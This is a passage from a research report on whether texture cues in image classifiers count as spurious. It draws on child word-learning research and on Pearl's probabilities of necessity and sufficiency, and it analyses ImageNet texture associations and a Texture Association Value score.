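Under the relevance standard, a cue is spurious if it has nothing to do with what the label describes, even if it keeps predicting the label. If the pneumonia system had never left its original hospitals, and their pneumonia rates had never changed, the metal tokens would have kept predicting the diagnosis about as well as before. Most people would still object that a token has nothing to do with a patient's lungs. Applying this standard doesn't require forecasting the conditions in which the classifier will be used.

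This standard's weakness is that few researchers explain what makes a cue relevant. Ye and colleagues count all texture and background as non-essential, so by their definition the grid, the paisley and the pasture are all spurious.

Their formal definition doesn't justify including texture. It assumes from the start that the attribute is spurious, and the problem it describes is that the attribute occurs with more than one class, so a model relying on it gets one of the classes wrong. A grid fits this description because waffles and waffle irons both have one. But wheels fit it too, because cars and trucks both have them, and hardly anyone would call wheels non-essential to a car. If two classes share a cue, it follows only that the cue can't separate them on its own.

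Other researchers call a cue spurious if it lies outside the object. Bell and Wang cite Singla and Feizi (2022), who found that flowers often appear with insects in ImageNet pictures and called the flowers spurious because they are not part of the insect. By this rule the pasture is irrelevant, but the waffle's grid and the apron's paisley are both acceptable because each is on the object. Neither version of relevance distinguishes between these two textures, since one rejects both and the other accepts both.

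Relevance depends on the task someone has set, including its label set, so it can't be determined from the picture alone. In one ImageNet photograph that Bell and Wang discuss, a person poses with a freshly caught tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet has classes for "tench", "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant. If "angler" were a class, the person holding the fish would be relevant too.

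A defender can accept this and call a cue relevant if changing it would change the correct label, given the list of classes. This is the same causal test described at the start of this section, so the grid counts as relevant, and the paisley and the pasture do not. Some researchers come close to this definition when they describe an irrelevant feature as neither necessary nor sufficient for the label. Both terms can be defined exactly as probabilities.

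### Human-likeness

Human-likeness was the least common of the four standards in the survey, but much of the case against texture depends on it. Bell and Wang illustrate it with an objection from Geirhos and colleagues, that a rule based only on texture misses "object recognition as it is understood for human vision".

The standard has a good argument behind it. People decide which label is correct, so a model that uses the same cues as people should tend to agree with them even about unusual pictures. Its mistakes should also be easier to predict. But the argument counts against texture only if people go by shape. For decades, psychologists have studied whether they do, mostly by teaching children made-up words.

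In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children an unfamiliar wooden object, called it a "dax", and asked whether other objects were also daxes. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, some had the same shape but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the original in size and texture but not in shape. The children judged by shape, and so did adults in later experiments.

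By about the age of two, children usually extend the name of a new solid object to other things of the same shape, a tendency known as the *shape bias*. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of research on it in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They concede that the first study falls short of today's expectations for sample size and statistical power but consider the effect robust.

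Children's shape bias weakens when an object looks alive. Jones, Smith and Landau reported in 1991 that adding eyes to an object changed which features children used. Smith, Jones and Landau explain in *Naming in young children* (1996) that children generally go by shape for solid, rigid objects but attend to other properties, such as texture, when the object has eyes.

Age and language also affect which cues children use. In the studies that Kucker and colleagues review, English-speaking two-year-olds went by shape even when an object had eyes or shoes. By three, they extended the name only to objects that resembled the original in several ways, including shape and texture. Japanese-speaking children already used both at two. The reviewers link this difference to Japanese grammar, which consistently marks whether a noun refers to something animate.

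A child who expects an animal to match in both shape and texture might not call the picture of a cat with elephant skin a cat. The 2018 experiment couldn't detect such a response because people had to pick one of 16 categories. A person could choose "cat" based on shape and still consider fur part of what a cat is.

The shape bias disappears for substances. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, taught children new words for unfamiliar solid objects and for substances such as hand cream and sawdust. After naming an object, the experimenter asked the child to choose between an object of the same shape in another material and pieces of the original material. After naming a substance, the experimenter offered another substance in the same arrangement and the original substance in a different arrangement.

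In the first experiment, the objects had more striking shapes than the substances, which could have explained the results. So in the second, the researchers gave the objects simple shapes, such as a pyramid or a pancake, and arranged most of the substances in complicated ones. The table shows how often the 24 children in each age group chose the item that matched the original in shape and number of pieces.

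| | New word for an object | New word for a substance |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds | 89% | 32% |
| Two-and-a-half-year-olds | 91% | 16% |

The older children followed the material in 84% of the substance trials. Materials differ in colour as well as texture, so these figures don't isolate texture. The age at which children reliably follow the material is also uncertain. *To have and to hold*, a later article on categorisation, puts the typical age for substances at four and notes that the results vary with the task and the items.

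The type of word also matters. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992), in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, summarise experiments by Landau and her colleagues in which three-year-olds extended nouns for objects by shape, but adjectives by colour or texture. Paisley fits this pattern well, since the word describes an apron rather than naming one.

Waffles are a less clear case. They are solid and countable, so the dax experiment suggests that people would name them by shape, but they are also food, and there is little research on how young children sort foods. Mura Paroche, Caton and colleagues (2017) reviewed 48 studies of children up to about three in *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* and concluded that researchers had barely examined the direct effects of categorising foods. An adult telling a round waffle from a pancake of the same size can use little besides the grid.

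A more general reason not to apply the shape bias to classifiers is that both children and adults rely on shape less for categories they know well. People know a classifier's classes, such as cats and trucks, very well. Nearly all of these experiments use new words, and Kucker and colleagues describe the bias as a first guess about what a new name means.

The bias also seems to be learned. Most nouns that children learn early, such as "ball" and "spoon", name solid objects that share a shape, and *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* traces the bias to this regularity. Kucker and colleagues report supporting evidence from training studies, in which teaching young children to attend to shape early made them learn nouns faster outside the laboratory. If this account is right, children prefer shape because it has predicted the names they have met so far.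 That is a good reason to expect shape to work for balls and spoons, but little reason to expect it to work for classes that differ mainly in their surface.

Even a complete account of human vision wouldn't always be the right target. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people. Bell and Wang add that most psychological research has used participants from Western, industrialised countries, and that some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. The difference between English-speaking and Japanese-speaking children is a small example.

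The standard can survive these objections if researchers apply it only to tasks where the goal is to name things as people do, and check each class separately. The grid is then probably acceptable and the paisley probably spurious. The apron verdict is uncertain because the dax experiment varied the material of a solid toy, and an apron is a soft garment. In the pasture case, Geirhos and colleagues report that people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings but lose much less than networks do when those surroundings are missing. A classifier would therefore be behaving like a person if it used the grass as a hint, but not if it depended on it.

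### Harmfulness

The best reason for having a separate standard of harm is that some correlations are real, stable and relevant but still do damage. Messages that mention minority groups are often abusive, because these groups receive so much abuse online. Bell and Wang describe programs that learn this correlation when trained to detect abuse, and then flag harmless messages because they contain words such as "gay" or "lesbian". Testing on more data of the same kind may not expose the problem, since the correlation will hold there too.

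Researchers disagree about what should count as harm. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the blond people are women, so a model trained to recognise hair colour tends to use gender as well. Researchers usually call this correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, although Bell and Wang think it unlikely to do significant harm. A harder case is an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman. Most nurses are women, but the images may also reinforce the stereotype. Whoever judges the model has to decide whether it should depict the world as it is or a fairer one.

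A defender can answer that developers make such decisions anyway, and that it is better to make them openly. For the question of texture, the more serious limitation is that harm depends on how people use the classifier, so it can't show what defines a class. The grid and the paisley are harmless in almost any setting. The pasture rule is a nuisance when a photo album misses a cow on a beach, but it could kill someone when a car misses a cow on the road, even though the cue and the class are the same.

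### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each standard to the three cues, assuming the list includes both "pancake" and "waffle". Relevance has three rows because researchers use the word in different ways.

| Standard | Waffle's grid | Apron's paisley | Cow's pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Acceptable where the grid is visible | Depends on the shop | Spurious once cows leave the grass |
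| Relevance: texture never counts | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Relevance: anything on the object counts | Acceptable | Acceptable | Spurious |
| Relevance: changing the cue changes the correct label | Acceptable | Spurious | Spurious |
| Human-likeness | Probably acceptable | Probably spurious | Acceptable as a hint |
| Harmfulness | Acceptable | Acceptable | Depends on the use |

Only the second row rejects the grid, because it assumes that no texture can define a class. The critics' second premise is that texture is not what makes an object a member of its class. That premise rests on the same assumption, so the second row's version of relevance can't independently support it.

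The row about changing the correct label comes closest to the distinction between class-defining and incidental texture. Generalisability is a separate matter of whether a rule will work in a particular place, and developers need to check both. For example, the grid makes something a waffle rather than a pancake, but a classifier that relies only on the grid will miss a waffle buried in whipped cream.

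## Textures that are necessary, sufficient or neither

To test whether changing a cue changes the correct label, a tester can remove the cue from an object that has it or add it to one that doesn't. The two tests can give different results. A waffle's grid may be necessary for the label, because without it the waffle could be just a pancake, but it isn't sufficient, because adding a grid to a bowl of soup doesn't make the soup a waffle.

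*Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999) defines separate measures of necessity and sufficiency. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that, in a case where both the cause and the effect occurred, the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that, in a case where neither occurred, the cause would have produced the effect. Courts are mostly interested in PN, because a plaintiff has to show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's action. A health official needs PS to estimate how many healthy people would fall ill if exposed to a chemical.

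### The definitions applied to words

Joshi, Pan and He applied both probabilities to text classifiers in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022). They objected that researchers used "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. A program that judges whether film reviews are positive may learn that Spielberg's name tends to appear in the positive ones. Replacing the name leaves a review as positive as it was, so there is no reason for the program to use it. A program that judges whether one sentence contradicts another may learn that "not" tends to appear in contradictions. But if someone blanks out "not", even a person may be unable to tell whether the sentences contradict each other.

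In slightly simplified notation, their definitions are:

PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, R = r, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, R = r, Y ≠ y )

X is the feature, and x is the value of interest, such as the word "not" at a certain place in the sentence. R is the rest of the example, and r is what it contains. Y is the correct label, and y is the label of interest, such as "contradiction". The vertical bar means "given that". Y(X = x) is the label the example would have if X were set to x, and Y(X ≠ x) is the label it would have if X were set to something else.

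The probability of necessity (PN) is how often the label changes when the feature is removed from examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often the label appears when the feature is added to examples that have neither.

PN and PS both depend on the rest of the example. If one sentence describes a happy woman and in the other she angrily says that something will not work, the sentences conflict with or without the "not". A film title such as *Titanic* is usually irrelevant to whether a review is positive, but it matters a great deal in a review that puts another film on the same level as *Titanic*. Joshi and colleagues calculate a single PN for a feature by averaging over all the examples that have both the feature and the label, and a single PS by averaging over those that have neither.

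They then define a feature's *spuriousness* as 1 − PS and divide spurious features into two groups. Irrelevant features, such as the director's name, have a low PN and a low PS. Other features, such as "not", have a low PS but a high PN, so they are necessary for the label but not sufficient.

Joshi and colleagues also estimated PN for three features of sentence pairs. They had a language model replace the relevant words, then labelled a random sample of 20 altered examples themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for heavy overlap in wording between the two sentences, and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks they had added to the data to create a meaningless correlation. The sample is too small to separate 0.8 from 0.7, but the contrast with the exclamation marks is clear.

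*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan 2022, first appeared in 2021) applies Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS) and probability of necessity (PN) to learned features, with pictures as its main example. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog makes "dog" the correct label, so the face has a high PS. Adding grass doesn't, even if dogs and grass often appear together. Wang and Jordan use PN to detect redundancy. If a network treats "dog's face and four legs" as one feature, that feature has a lower PN than the face alone, because a dog that loses a leg is still a dog.

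### The definitions applied to textures

Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Wang and Jordan apply PN and PS to texture. This report does so below, using purely illustrative numbers.

Suppose the feature is a grid on the surface and the only labels are "waffle" and "pancake". Testers smooth the grid off 100 waffles, and the correct label changes to "pancake" for 95 of them, so PN is 0.95. The other five might be so thick that people still recognise them as waffles. The testers then add a grid to 100 pancakes, and the correct label changes to "waffle" for 90 of them, so PS is 0.90. The other ten might be rolled up around a filling and remain pancakes.

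With eight more foods on the list, such as soup, salad and steak, the pictures that aren't waffles come from nine classes. If all ten classes are equally common and adding a grid never makes the classifier label any of the eight new foods a waffle, PS is (0.90 + 8 × 0) / 9 = 0.10. PN stays at 0.95 because the testers smooth the same waffles as before and get the same pancake labels.

For paisley and the label "apron", both numbers are 0, since neither removing the print nor adding it changes the label.

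A texture can also be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose pictures of cloth are labeled "patterned" or "plain". Printing paisley on plain cloth always makes it patterned, so PS is 1. But if the maker of a paisley cloth had not used paisley, the cloth would probably have had stripes or flowers. If it would have been plain in only 10 of 100 cases, PN is 0.10.

| Texture and label | Label set | PN | PS | Spuriousness (1 − PS) |
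|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, "waffle" | Waffle, pancake | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Grid, "waffle" | Waffle, pancake, eight other foods | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Paisley, "apron" | Apron, lab coat | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Paisley, "patterned" | Patterned, plain | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |

Joshi and colleagues' definition makes the grid on the longer list 0.90 spurious, almost as spurious as the apron's paisley. Yet a classifier that ignored the grid couldn't tell most waffles from pancakes. Joshi and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word, and they suggest that in practice a feature with a high PS could count as non-spurious. The grid would still count as spurious, because its PS is low. They also write that a link like the one between "not" and a review's sentiment isn't spurious in itself, which is hard to reconcile with a definition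 that makes it spurious.

*Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of methods for locating concepts inside neural networks, uses nearly the opposite test. It counts a feature as spurious if the feature predicts a concept but isn't causally necessary for it, that is, if its PN is low. This test classifies the waffle's grid and the apron's paisley correctly. But it would wrongly count paisley as a spurious sign of patterned cloth, because cloth with paisley on it is patterned by definition.

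The *class-defining* textures of the earlier sections are those with a high PN. PN adds the idea of degree, and PS adds a warning about how far the texture can be trusted on its own. A single score for both loses this information. The usual candidate is the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the chance that the label responds to the feature in both directions. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification*, give its relation to the other two:

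PNS = P(feature and label both present) × PN + P(both absent) × PS

If every waffle has a grid and nothing else does, PNS on the two-class list is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90, or about 0.93. On the ten-class list it is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10, or about 0.19. Anyone who saw only the second score might discard the grid. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses PNS with networks that learn new classes in stages, so the label set keeps growing.

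### Why the verdict depends on the label set

PS fell because it depends on how common the effect's other causes are. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) illustrates this with a fire that starts when someone strikes a match in a room. The match and the oxygen in the air are equally necessary, since the fire needed both. But the PS of the match is roughly the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1, while the PS of the oxygen is roughly the probability that someone strikes a match, which is close to 0.

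Besides a grid, a waffle needs a flat piece of cooked batter. When every picture that isn't a waffle shows a pancake, the batter is almost always there, so adding a grid is usually sufficient and the grid acts like the match. When only one in nine shows a pancake, the batter is usually missing and the grid is more like the oxygen. The grid's role in making something a waffle is the same in both cases, so a separate PS for each rival class, here 0.90 for pancakes and 0 for soup, is more informative than an average over whatever mixture of classes a dataset happens to contain.

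The probability of necessity (PN) can also depend on the list of labels. Leopards and jaguars are large cats with similar coats, but a jaguar's rosettes are larger and often have small dots inside. If the labels are "leopard" and "jaguar", repainting either cat's coat with the other's rosettes will usually change the label that people give the picture, so the spots have a high PN and a high probability of sufficiency (PS).

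If the labels are "leopard" and "sofa", both numbers drop to 0. The spots aren't necessary, because a leopard with any other coat still doesn't look like a sofa, and they aren't sufficient, because a sofa can have a leopard-print cover. If "jaguar" is also a label, the spots are necessary again to tell leopards from jaguars, but a classifier that uses only the spots will mistake some sofas for leopards.

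Adding a class therefore affects the two numbers differently. It can raise PN, because the altered picture might match the new class better. It can't lower PN unless the new class takes over some of the pictures that used to carry the label. PS can move either way. It rises when the new class differs from the labelled class mainly in its surface, as when "jaguar" is added to "leopard" and "sofa". It falls when the new class also differs in other ways, as "soup" does.

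### Using a texture and using it alone

Joshi and colleagues argue that when a feature is necessary, a good model's answers *should* depend on it. The dependence becomes a fault only when the model doesn't also use the other features that matter, for example by classifying every review that contains "not" as negative. They say this might happen either because "not" appears in all the negative training reviews and none of the positive ones, or because the model hasn't learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negative.

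A classifier that answers "waffle" whenever it sees a grid will misclassify a steak with crosshatched grill marks. One that answers "waffle" only when it sees a grid on cooked batter will avoid that mistake. A classifier that ignores grids altogether will avoid it too, but will confuse waffles with pancakes. The first two classifiers both "rely on texture", but only the first has a problem.

To test a classifier on an irrelevant texture, testers can change the texture and check that the answer stays the same. Doing this to a waffle's grid would penalise a classifier for correctly switching to "pancake". If a texture is necessary, the answer should change when the texture is removed, and also when the texture stays but the rest of the picture becomes something else. Tests that combine one class's shape with another's texture, and count the shape's class as correct, treat every texture as if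 its PN were 0.

Tests that keep the feature and change everything else can be hard for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues examined the language model RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs that share most of their words although the first sentence doesn't imply the second. The model got 93.6% of such pairs right when they came from the same source as its training data, but only 56.2% when they came from a set written specially for such tests. The special set also required understanding grammar, such as the passive voice, that rarely mattered in the ordinary examples, so the model's low score there can't be due only to reliance on shared words. Similarly, a classifier that calls a grilled steak a waffle may be relying on the grid pattern, or it may have seen few steaks photographed from above.

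PN and PS as defined here concern the correct label, so they don't yet describe any classifier. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, calculate similar quantities for a network. They switch off one of its internal features at a time and compare its outputs with and without that feature. The results describe which features the network uses, regardless of whether it should use them.

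Comparing a feature's PN for the classifier's answer with its PN for the correct label defines "defect" fairly exactly. If removing paisley changes a classifier's answer in 90% of apron pictures but never changes the correct label, the classifier relies on paisley too much. If removing the grid changes the correct label for 95% of waffles but changes the classifier's answer for only 20%, it relies on the grid too little. Joshi and colleagues suggest training models to match the correct PN and PS of each feature, though they note that this would require collecting altered examples for one feature at a time. Erasing a necessary feature from the network lowered accuracy in their experiments, so it can't replace this training.

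### Does the texture cause the label?

A leopard has spots because it is a leopard, so in nature class causes texture. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) seem to reverse this by treating texture as the cause of class.

Wang and Jordan assume that people label each picture by describing what they perceive in it. The animal's species produces its coat, the coat affects the picture, and the picture determines the label. On this assumption, texture affects the label through the labelling rule rather than through biology, so it makes sense to say that changing the coat in the picture would change the label, even though it would do nothing to the animal.

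The assumption doesn't always hold. Suppose a hospital labels tissue scans as cancerous or benign according to what later happened to the patient. Altering a scan's texture doesn't change what happened to the patient, so every texture in the scan has a PN of 0, including those that a good pathologist looks for. The definitions are then useful only if "correct label" means what an expert would conclude from the altered scan alone. With that meaning they measure a different quantity, and the expert may be wrong.

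Someone also has to decide what the label of an altered picture would be, and people can reasonably disagree. A cook might hold that a waffle is batter cooked in a waffle iron. By that rule, a smoothed picture of a waffle still shows a waffle, so the grid's PN is 0. A diner who goes by appearance would arrive at the example's PN of 0.95. PN and PS can't settle this disagreement, but they show that it is about the labelling rule. The people building the dataset should settle that rule before they accuse a classifier of using the wrong cue.

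Even a shared rule leaves doubtful cases. Hampton (2015), in *Categories, Prototypes and Exemplars*, explains that most everyday categories have a borderline region where people answer slowly and inconsistently. A PN of 0.95 could mean that everyone agrees the label changed for 95 waffles out of 100, or that 95% of people think the label of each waffle changed. It would be sensible to report which meaning is intended.

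Counting labels in the original pictures is no way around these judgements. Tian and Pearl give a formula that works from frequencies alone:

PN = [P(label | feature) − P(label | no feature)] / P(label | feature)

In the earlier invented collection of 500 aprons and 500 lab coats, 450 aprons and 25 lab coats are paisley. Aprons make up 450 of the 475 paisley garments (94.7%) and 50 of the 525 others (9.5%). The formula gives a PN of 0.90, which would make paisley nearly as necessary to an apron as the grid is to a waffle.

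The formula is valid only if the feature never prevents the label and if nothing distorts the comparison between examples with and without the feature. The paisley breaks the latter condition, because manufacturers choose the fabric according to the garment they are making. Tian and Pearl give a corrected version for such cases:

PN = [P(label) − P(label if the feature were removed everywhere)] / P(feature and label)

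Half the garments are aprons, and half would still be aprons if all the paisley were removed, so PN is (0.50 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 0. The second 0.50 has to come from an experiment or from knowledge of what an apron is, because it can't be calculated from the collection.

### Can a texture change while everything else stays the same?

The definitions require the rest of the example to stay fixed. This is fairly easy with text, since an editor can delete "not" and leave the other words alone, but images don't divide as neatly into separate parts.

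Paisley is easy to test separately from shape, because a manufacturer can sew the same apron from two fabrics and photograph both. A waffle's grid is harder to isolate because it consists of pockets with walls and shadows. Smoothing it away also removes part of the waffle's local shape, and perhaps the notches along its edge, so if the label changes, the tester can't be sure that texture was responsible. Image filters, such as the one Burgert and colleagues used, have the same problem.

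Whether a waffle's pockets count as texture or local shape may not matter much in practice, since a classifier can use them either way. The distinction matters more for the general claim that texture doesn't define classes. Counting every pocket, scale and hexagonal cell as shape would protect that claim from almost any counterexample, but it would leave very little that counts as texture.

The PN of a texture also depends on what replaces the texture. For Joshi and colleagues, removing a word means replacing it with a random word that fits the context. Wang and Jordan define an alteration to a picture similarly, holding the picture's underlying design fixed and averaging over the pictures that lack the feature, weighted by how likely each is. A leopard's spots, for example, have a high PN if jaguar rosettes replace them. If a plain tan coat replaces them, people who must choose between "leopard"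 and "jaguar" can go only by the animal's build, and many leopards may keep their label. A reported PN therefore means little without a description of the replacement.

Some replacements produce pictures unlike any photograph, such as a cat with elephant skin. Wang and Jordan point out that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel patterns, and that labelled data don't determine the right label outside that part. The "correct" label for the cat with elephant skin is whatever people decide to call it, and people aren't used to labelling such images.

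Pearl describes the probability of necessity (PN) as emphasising the absence of other processes that could sustain the effect. In a photograph of a whole cat, the outline is such a process. It is enough for the label "cat", so removing the fur changes nothing and the fur's PN is 0. In a close-up that shows only a patch of fur, removing the fur leaves nothing to recognise. The average PN of fur therefore depends on the proportion of close-ups in the collection. A low average doesn't show that a classifier should ignore fur, because the classifier may need it in pictures where the outline is missing.

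### Defining and characteristic features

Psychologists studying how people understand words made a similar distinction decades earlier. In 1974 Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips proposed that people represent a word's meaning as a list of features. Members of a category must have its *defining* features. Typical members also have its *characteristic* features, such as flight in birds, but members don't have to have these to belong.

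In Hampton's account of their model, a person deciding whether a robin is a bird first quickly estimates how similar the two are overall. If the similarity is very high or very low, the person answers at once. If it is in between, as with a penguin or a bat, the person then checks the defining features one by one.

Children seem to rely on characteristic features before defining ones, a change that Keil and Batterman described in 1984 as a "characteristic-to-defining shift". *Logical word learning* illustrates it with the word "robber", which young children tend to apply to people who are mean and older children to people who take things. A classifier that labels garments by their paisley pattern relies on a characteristic feature, as the younger children do, but more training won't necessarily make it use defining features instead.

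A feature can be characteristic of a category without being essential to it, even if every member has it. In *The Classical View*, Smith and Medin (1981) imagine that no bachelor wears a wedding band. Going without a ring would then be as universal among bachelors as being unmarried, but only being unmarried would be essential. PN reflects the same distinction. A bachelor who marries stops being a bachelor, but one who puts on a ring does not, so going without a ring has a PN of 0. Likewise, paisley would have a PN of 0 even if every apron were paisley.

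For many classes, the defining features may not be visible at all. Smith and Medin distinguish a concept's *core*, which determines what belongs to it, from the *identification procedure* people use to recognise examples. The core can include functions, such as a cup's ability to hold liquid. An apron's core is presumably that people wear it to protect their clothes, which involves neither a paisley pattern nor the apron's outline. The critics' second premise, that texture is not what makes an object a member of its class, is therefore true of aprons, but it is equally true of their shape, so it gives no reason to prefer one cue to the other. A classifier has only the picture, so all its cues belong to the identification procedure, and it needs the cues that best predict which of its given labels applies.

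A more radical objection is that many classes have no defining features. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued this for games. Solitaire has no opposing teams, ring-around-a-rosy has no winner, and professional footballers may not find their matches amusing. Smith and Medin reply that these examples show only that nobody has found the defining features yet, but they regard decades of failure to find them as serious evidence that they don't exist.

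Experiments support the objection. Hampton describes studies in which some people list the attributes of a category such as "sport" and others judge which activities have them. No set of attributes fits all the sports and nothing else. Rosch and Mervis reported in 1975 that many everyday categories also lack a defining set, and that their members share overlapping attributes and differ in how typical they are. These results undermined the 1974 model, because people can't check defining features that don't exist. The model also predicted that errors would come from the quick first stage, but Hampton found that they tend to be slow.

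This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a fixed division between textures that define a class and textures that don't, but less of one for PN, which doesn't require a feature that every member shares. Suppose something belongs to a class if it has at least three of four features, one of which is a texture. Of 100 members, 60 have all four features and 40 have exactly three, and 30 of those 40 have the texture. Without the texture, the 60 would still have three features and stay in the class, but the 30 would drop out. Since 90 members have the texture, PN is 30/90, or 0.33. The texture isn't a defining feature, since ten members lack it, but a classifier that ignored it couldn't tell those 30 members from outsiders with the same two other features.

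## Which textures ImageNet classifiers have learned

PN and PS describe which textures matter to the correct label, but a classifier may have learned others. Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, tested this by showing a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs that consist mostly of texture and recording which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes it assigned to each. The photographs came from the Describable Textures Dataset, which contains 5,640 images in 47 groups such as "bubbly", "scaly" and "polka-dotted".

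For each texture, the researchers calculated the share of photographs that a model assigned to each class. Because they hadn't picked the textures to match particular classes, as Geirhos and colleagues had done with elephant skin, they could find associations that nobody had predicted. The table shows ResNet-50's most common answer for each of five textures, and how often ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-152 gave that answer.

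| Texture | Most common answer | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | Honeycomb | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Waffled | Waffle iron | 42.7% | 53.3% |
| Dotted | Bib | 24.8% | 41.5% |
| Paisley | Velvet | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| Scaly | Honeycomb | 13.5% | 9.4% |

Hoak and McDaniel distinguish associations that appeared as people would expect, those that appeared unexpectedly, and those that people would expect but that didn't appear.

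Honeycomb is their example of an expected association. The texture defines the class, since a slab of wax without cells is hardly a honeycomb. But the honeycombed photographs show hexagonal patterns ranging from bees' combs to bathroom tiles, and "honeycomb" is the wrong label for the tiles. It may still have been the best answer available, because the network had to choose an ImageNet class and there is none for bathroom tiles.

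The waffled photographs also got the label people would expect, but it is doubtful that the grid defines a waffle iron. An open appliance with flat plates would be a sandwich press, but ImageNet has no class for those either, so "waffle iron" might still be the closest label.

The link between dots and bibs was unexpected, and the dots are incidental because a bib doesn't need them to be a bib. Hoak and McDaniel looked through some of ImageNet's training pictures of bibs and easily found several with dots, which probably explains the association. They didn't count the dotted bibs or check how common dots are in other classes. The larger network made this association more often, so a bigger network doesn't necessarily drop an incidental texture.

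The top three answers for scaly photographs were "honeycomb", "tile roof" and "wool", rather than the fish or reptiles people would expect. Hoak and McDaniel suggest that the network missed this association because the training pictures of these animals showed too little variety of scales, or because it learned their shapes or colours instead. A simpler possibility is that many scaly photographs did go to these animals, but were spread across too many classes for any one to reach the top three. The top three answers cover only 27% of the scaly photographs, and ImageNet has dozens of classes of fish, snakes and lizards.

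Scales may well be what distinguishes a snake from a garden hose. They are less useful for telling one kind of snake from another, which depends more on colours and markings. A network could therefore need scales to recognise a snake, yet fail to identify the kind of snake from scales alone.

As with Kim and colleagues' texture pictures, a network can recognise a texture shown alone without relying on it to classify objects. The honeycomb result therefore doesn't establish Hoak and McDaniel's inference that the network relies mainly on texture, rather than colour or shape, for such classes.

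Even a class that the network often predicts for a texture may not be specifically associated with that texture. "Velvet" is among the ResNet-50's top three predictions for 19 of the 47 textures, including "stained", "wrinkled" and "marbled". Velvet has no shape of its own, so the network may predict it when a picture shows a surface and no recognisable object.

### The Texture Association Value

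Hoak and colleagues, who wrote the paper with the waffle and apron examples, devised a score that gives less weight to such catch-all classes. They call it the Texture Association Value. To calculate it, Hoak and colleagues showed eight ImageNet networks 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 textures, or 6,480 per texture on average. They report mainly on the ResNet-50. For each pair of a texture and a class, the score multiplies four factors:

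Score = PT × (1 − TH) × PO × (1 − OH)

- PT is the share of the texture's pictures that the network assigns to the class.
- TH is the entropy of the texture's answers, a measure of how widely the network scatters the texture's pictures among the classes.
- PO is the texture's share of all the pictures that the network assigns to the class.
- OH is the entropy of the class, a measure of how many different textures end up in it and how evenly.

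Entropy is the sum of each share multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is 0 when everything falls into one category and highest when everything is spread evenly across the categories.

An invented example has three textures, three classes and 100 pictures of each texture.

| | Called waffle iron | Called apron | Called velvet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waffled | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Paisley | 0 | 20 | 80 |
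| Wrinkled | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Here the entropies are divided by their largest possible value, the logarithm of 3, so that they run from 0 to 1.

| Pair | PT | 1 − TH | PO | 1 − OH | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waffled, waffle iron | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Wrinkled, velvet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Paisley, apron | 0.20 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Paisley, velvet | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

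A texture and a label can score highly as a pair even when the network usually gives that texture a different label. The network labels paisley "velvet" four times as often as "apron", but "apron" gets the higher score because the network gives no other texture that label. This may explain why apron and paisley are among the 50 highest-scoring pairs published in the later study, although "apron" was not among the ResNet-50's top three answers for paisley photographs in the earlier one.

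The published formulas don't specify the base of the logarithm or divide the entropies by their maximum. With natural logarithms and 1,000 classes, an entropy can reach 6.9, so 1 minus the entropy can be negative. Negative values wouldn't be rare. In Hoak and McDaniel's figures, honeycombed is the most concentrated of the 47 textures by top answer, and even its entropy would be at least 1.13. If both entropies exceeded 1, the two negative factors would multiply to a positive number, and the pair would score higher the more scattered the answers were.

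The published ranking looks sensible, with braided textures and knots at the top, so the researchers may have scaled the entropies in their calculations. The chart shows scores between 0 and 1 but labels them "normalized", so they could have been rescaled afterwards. Anyone reusing the score should divide each entropy by its maximum, as in the example.

The ranking also differs from the earlier results, which affects what counts as a learned texture. It pairs dots with strainers and stripes with chimes and radiators, whereas in the first study dotted photographs were most often classified as bibs and striped ones as zebras. The difference may come partly from the new formula and partly from the pictures, since a photograph of stripes can include a zebra.

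Hoak and colleagues also report that the ResNet-50 classified over 25,000 of the synthetic pictures with more than 96% confidence. They conclude that texture alone is enough for a confident answer. That is true of those pictures, which are only about 7% of the collection.

### From texture pictures to ordinary photographs

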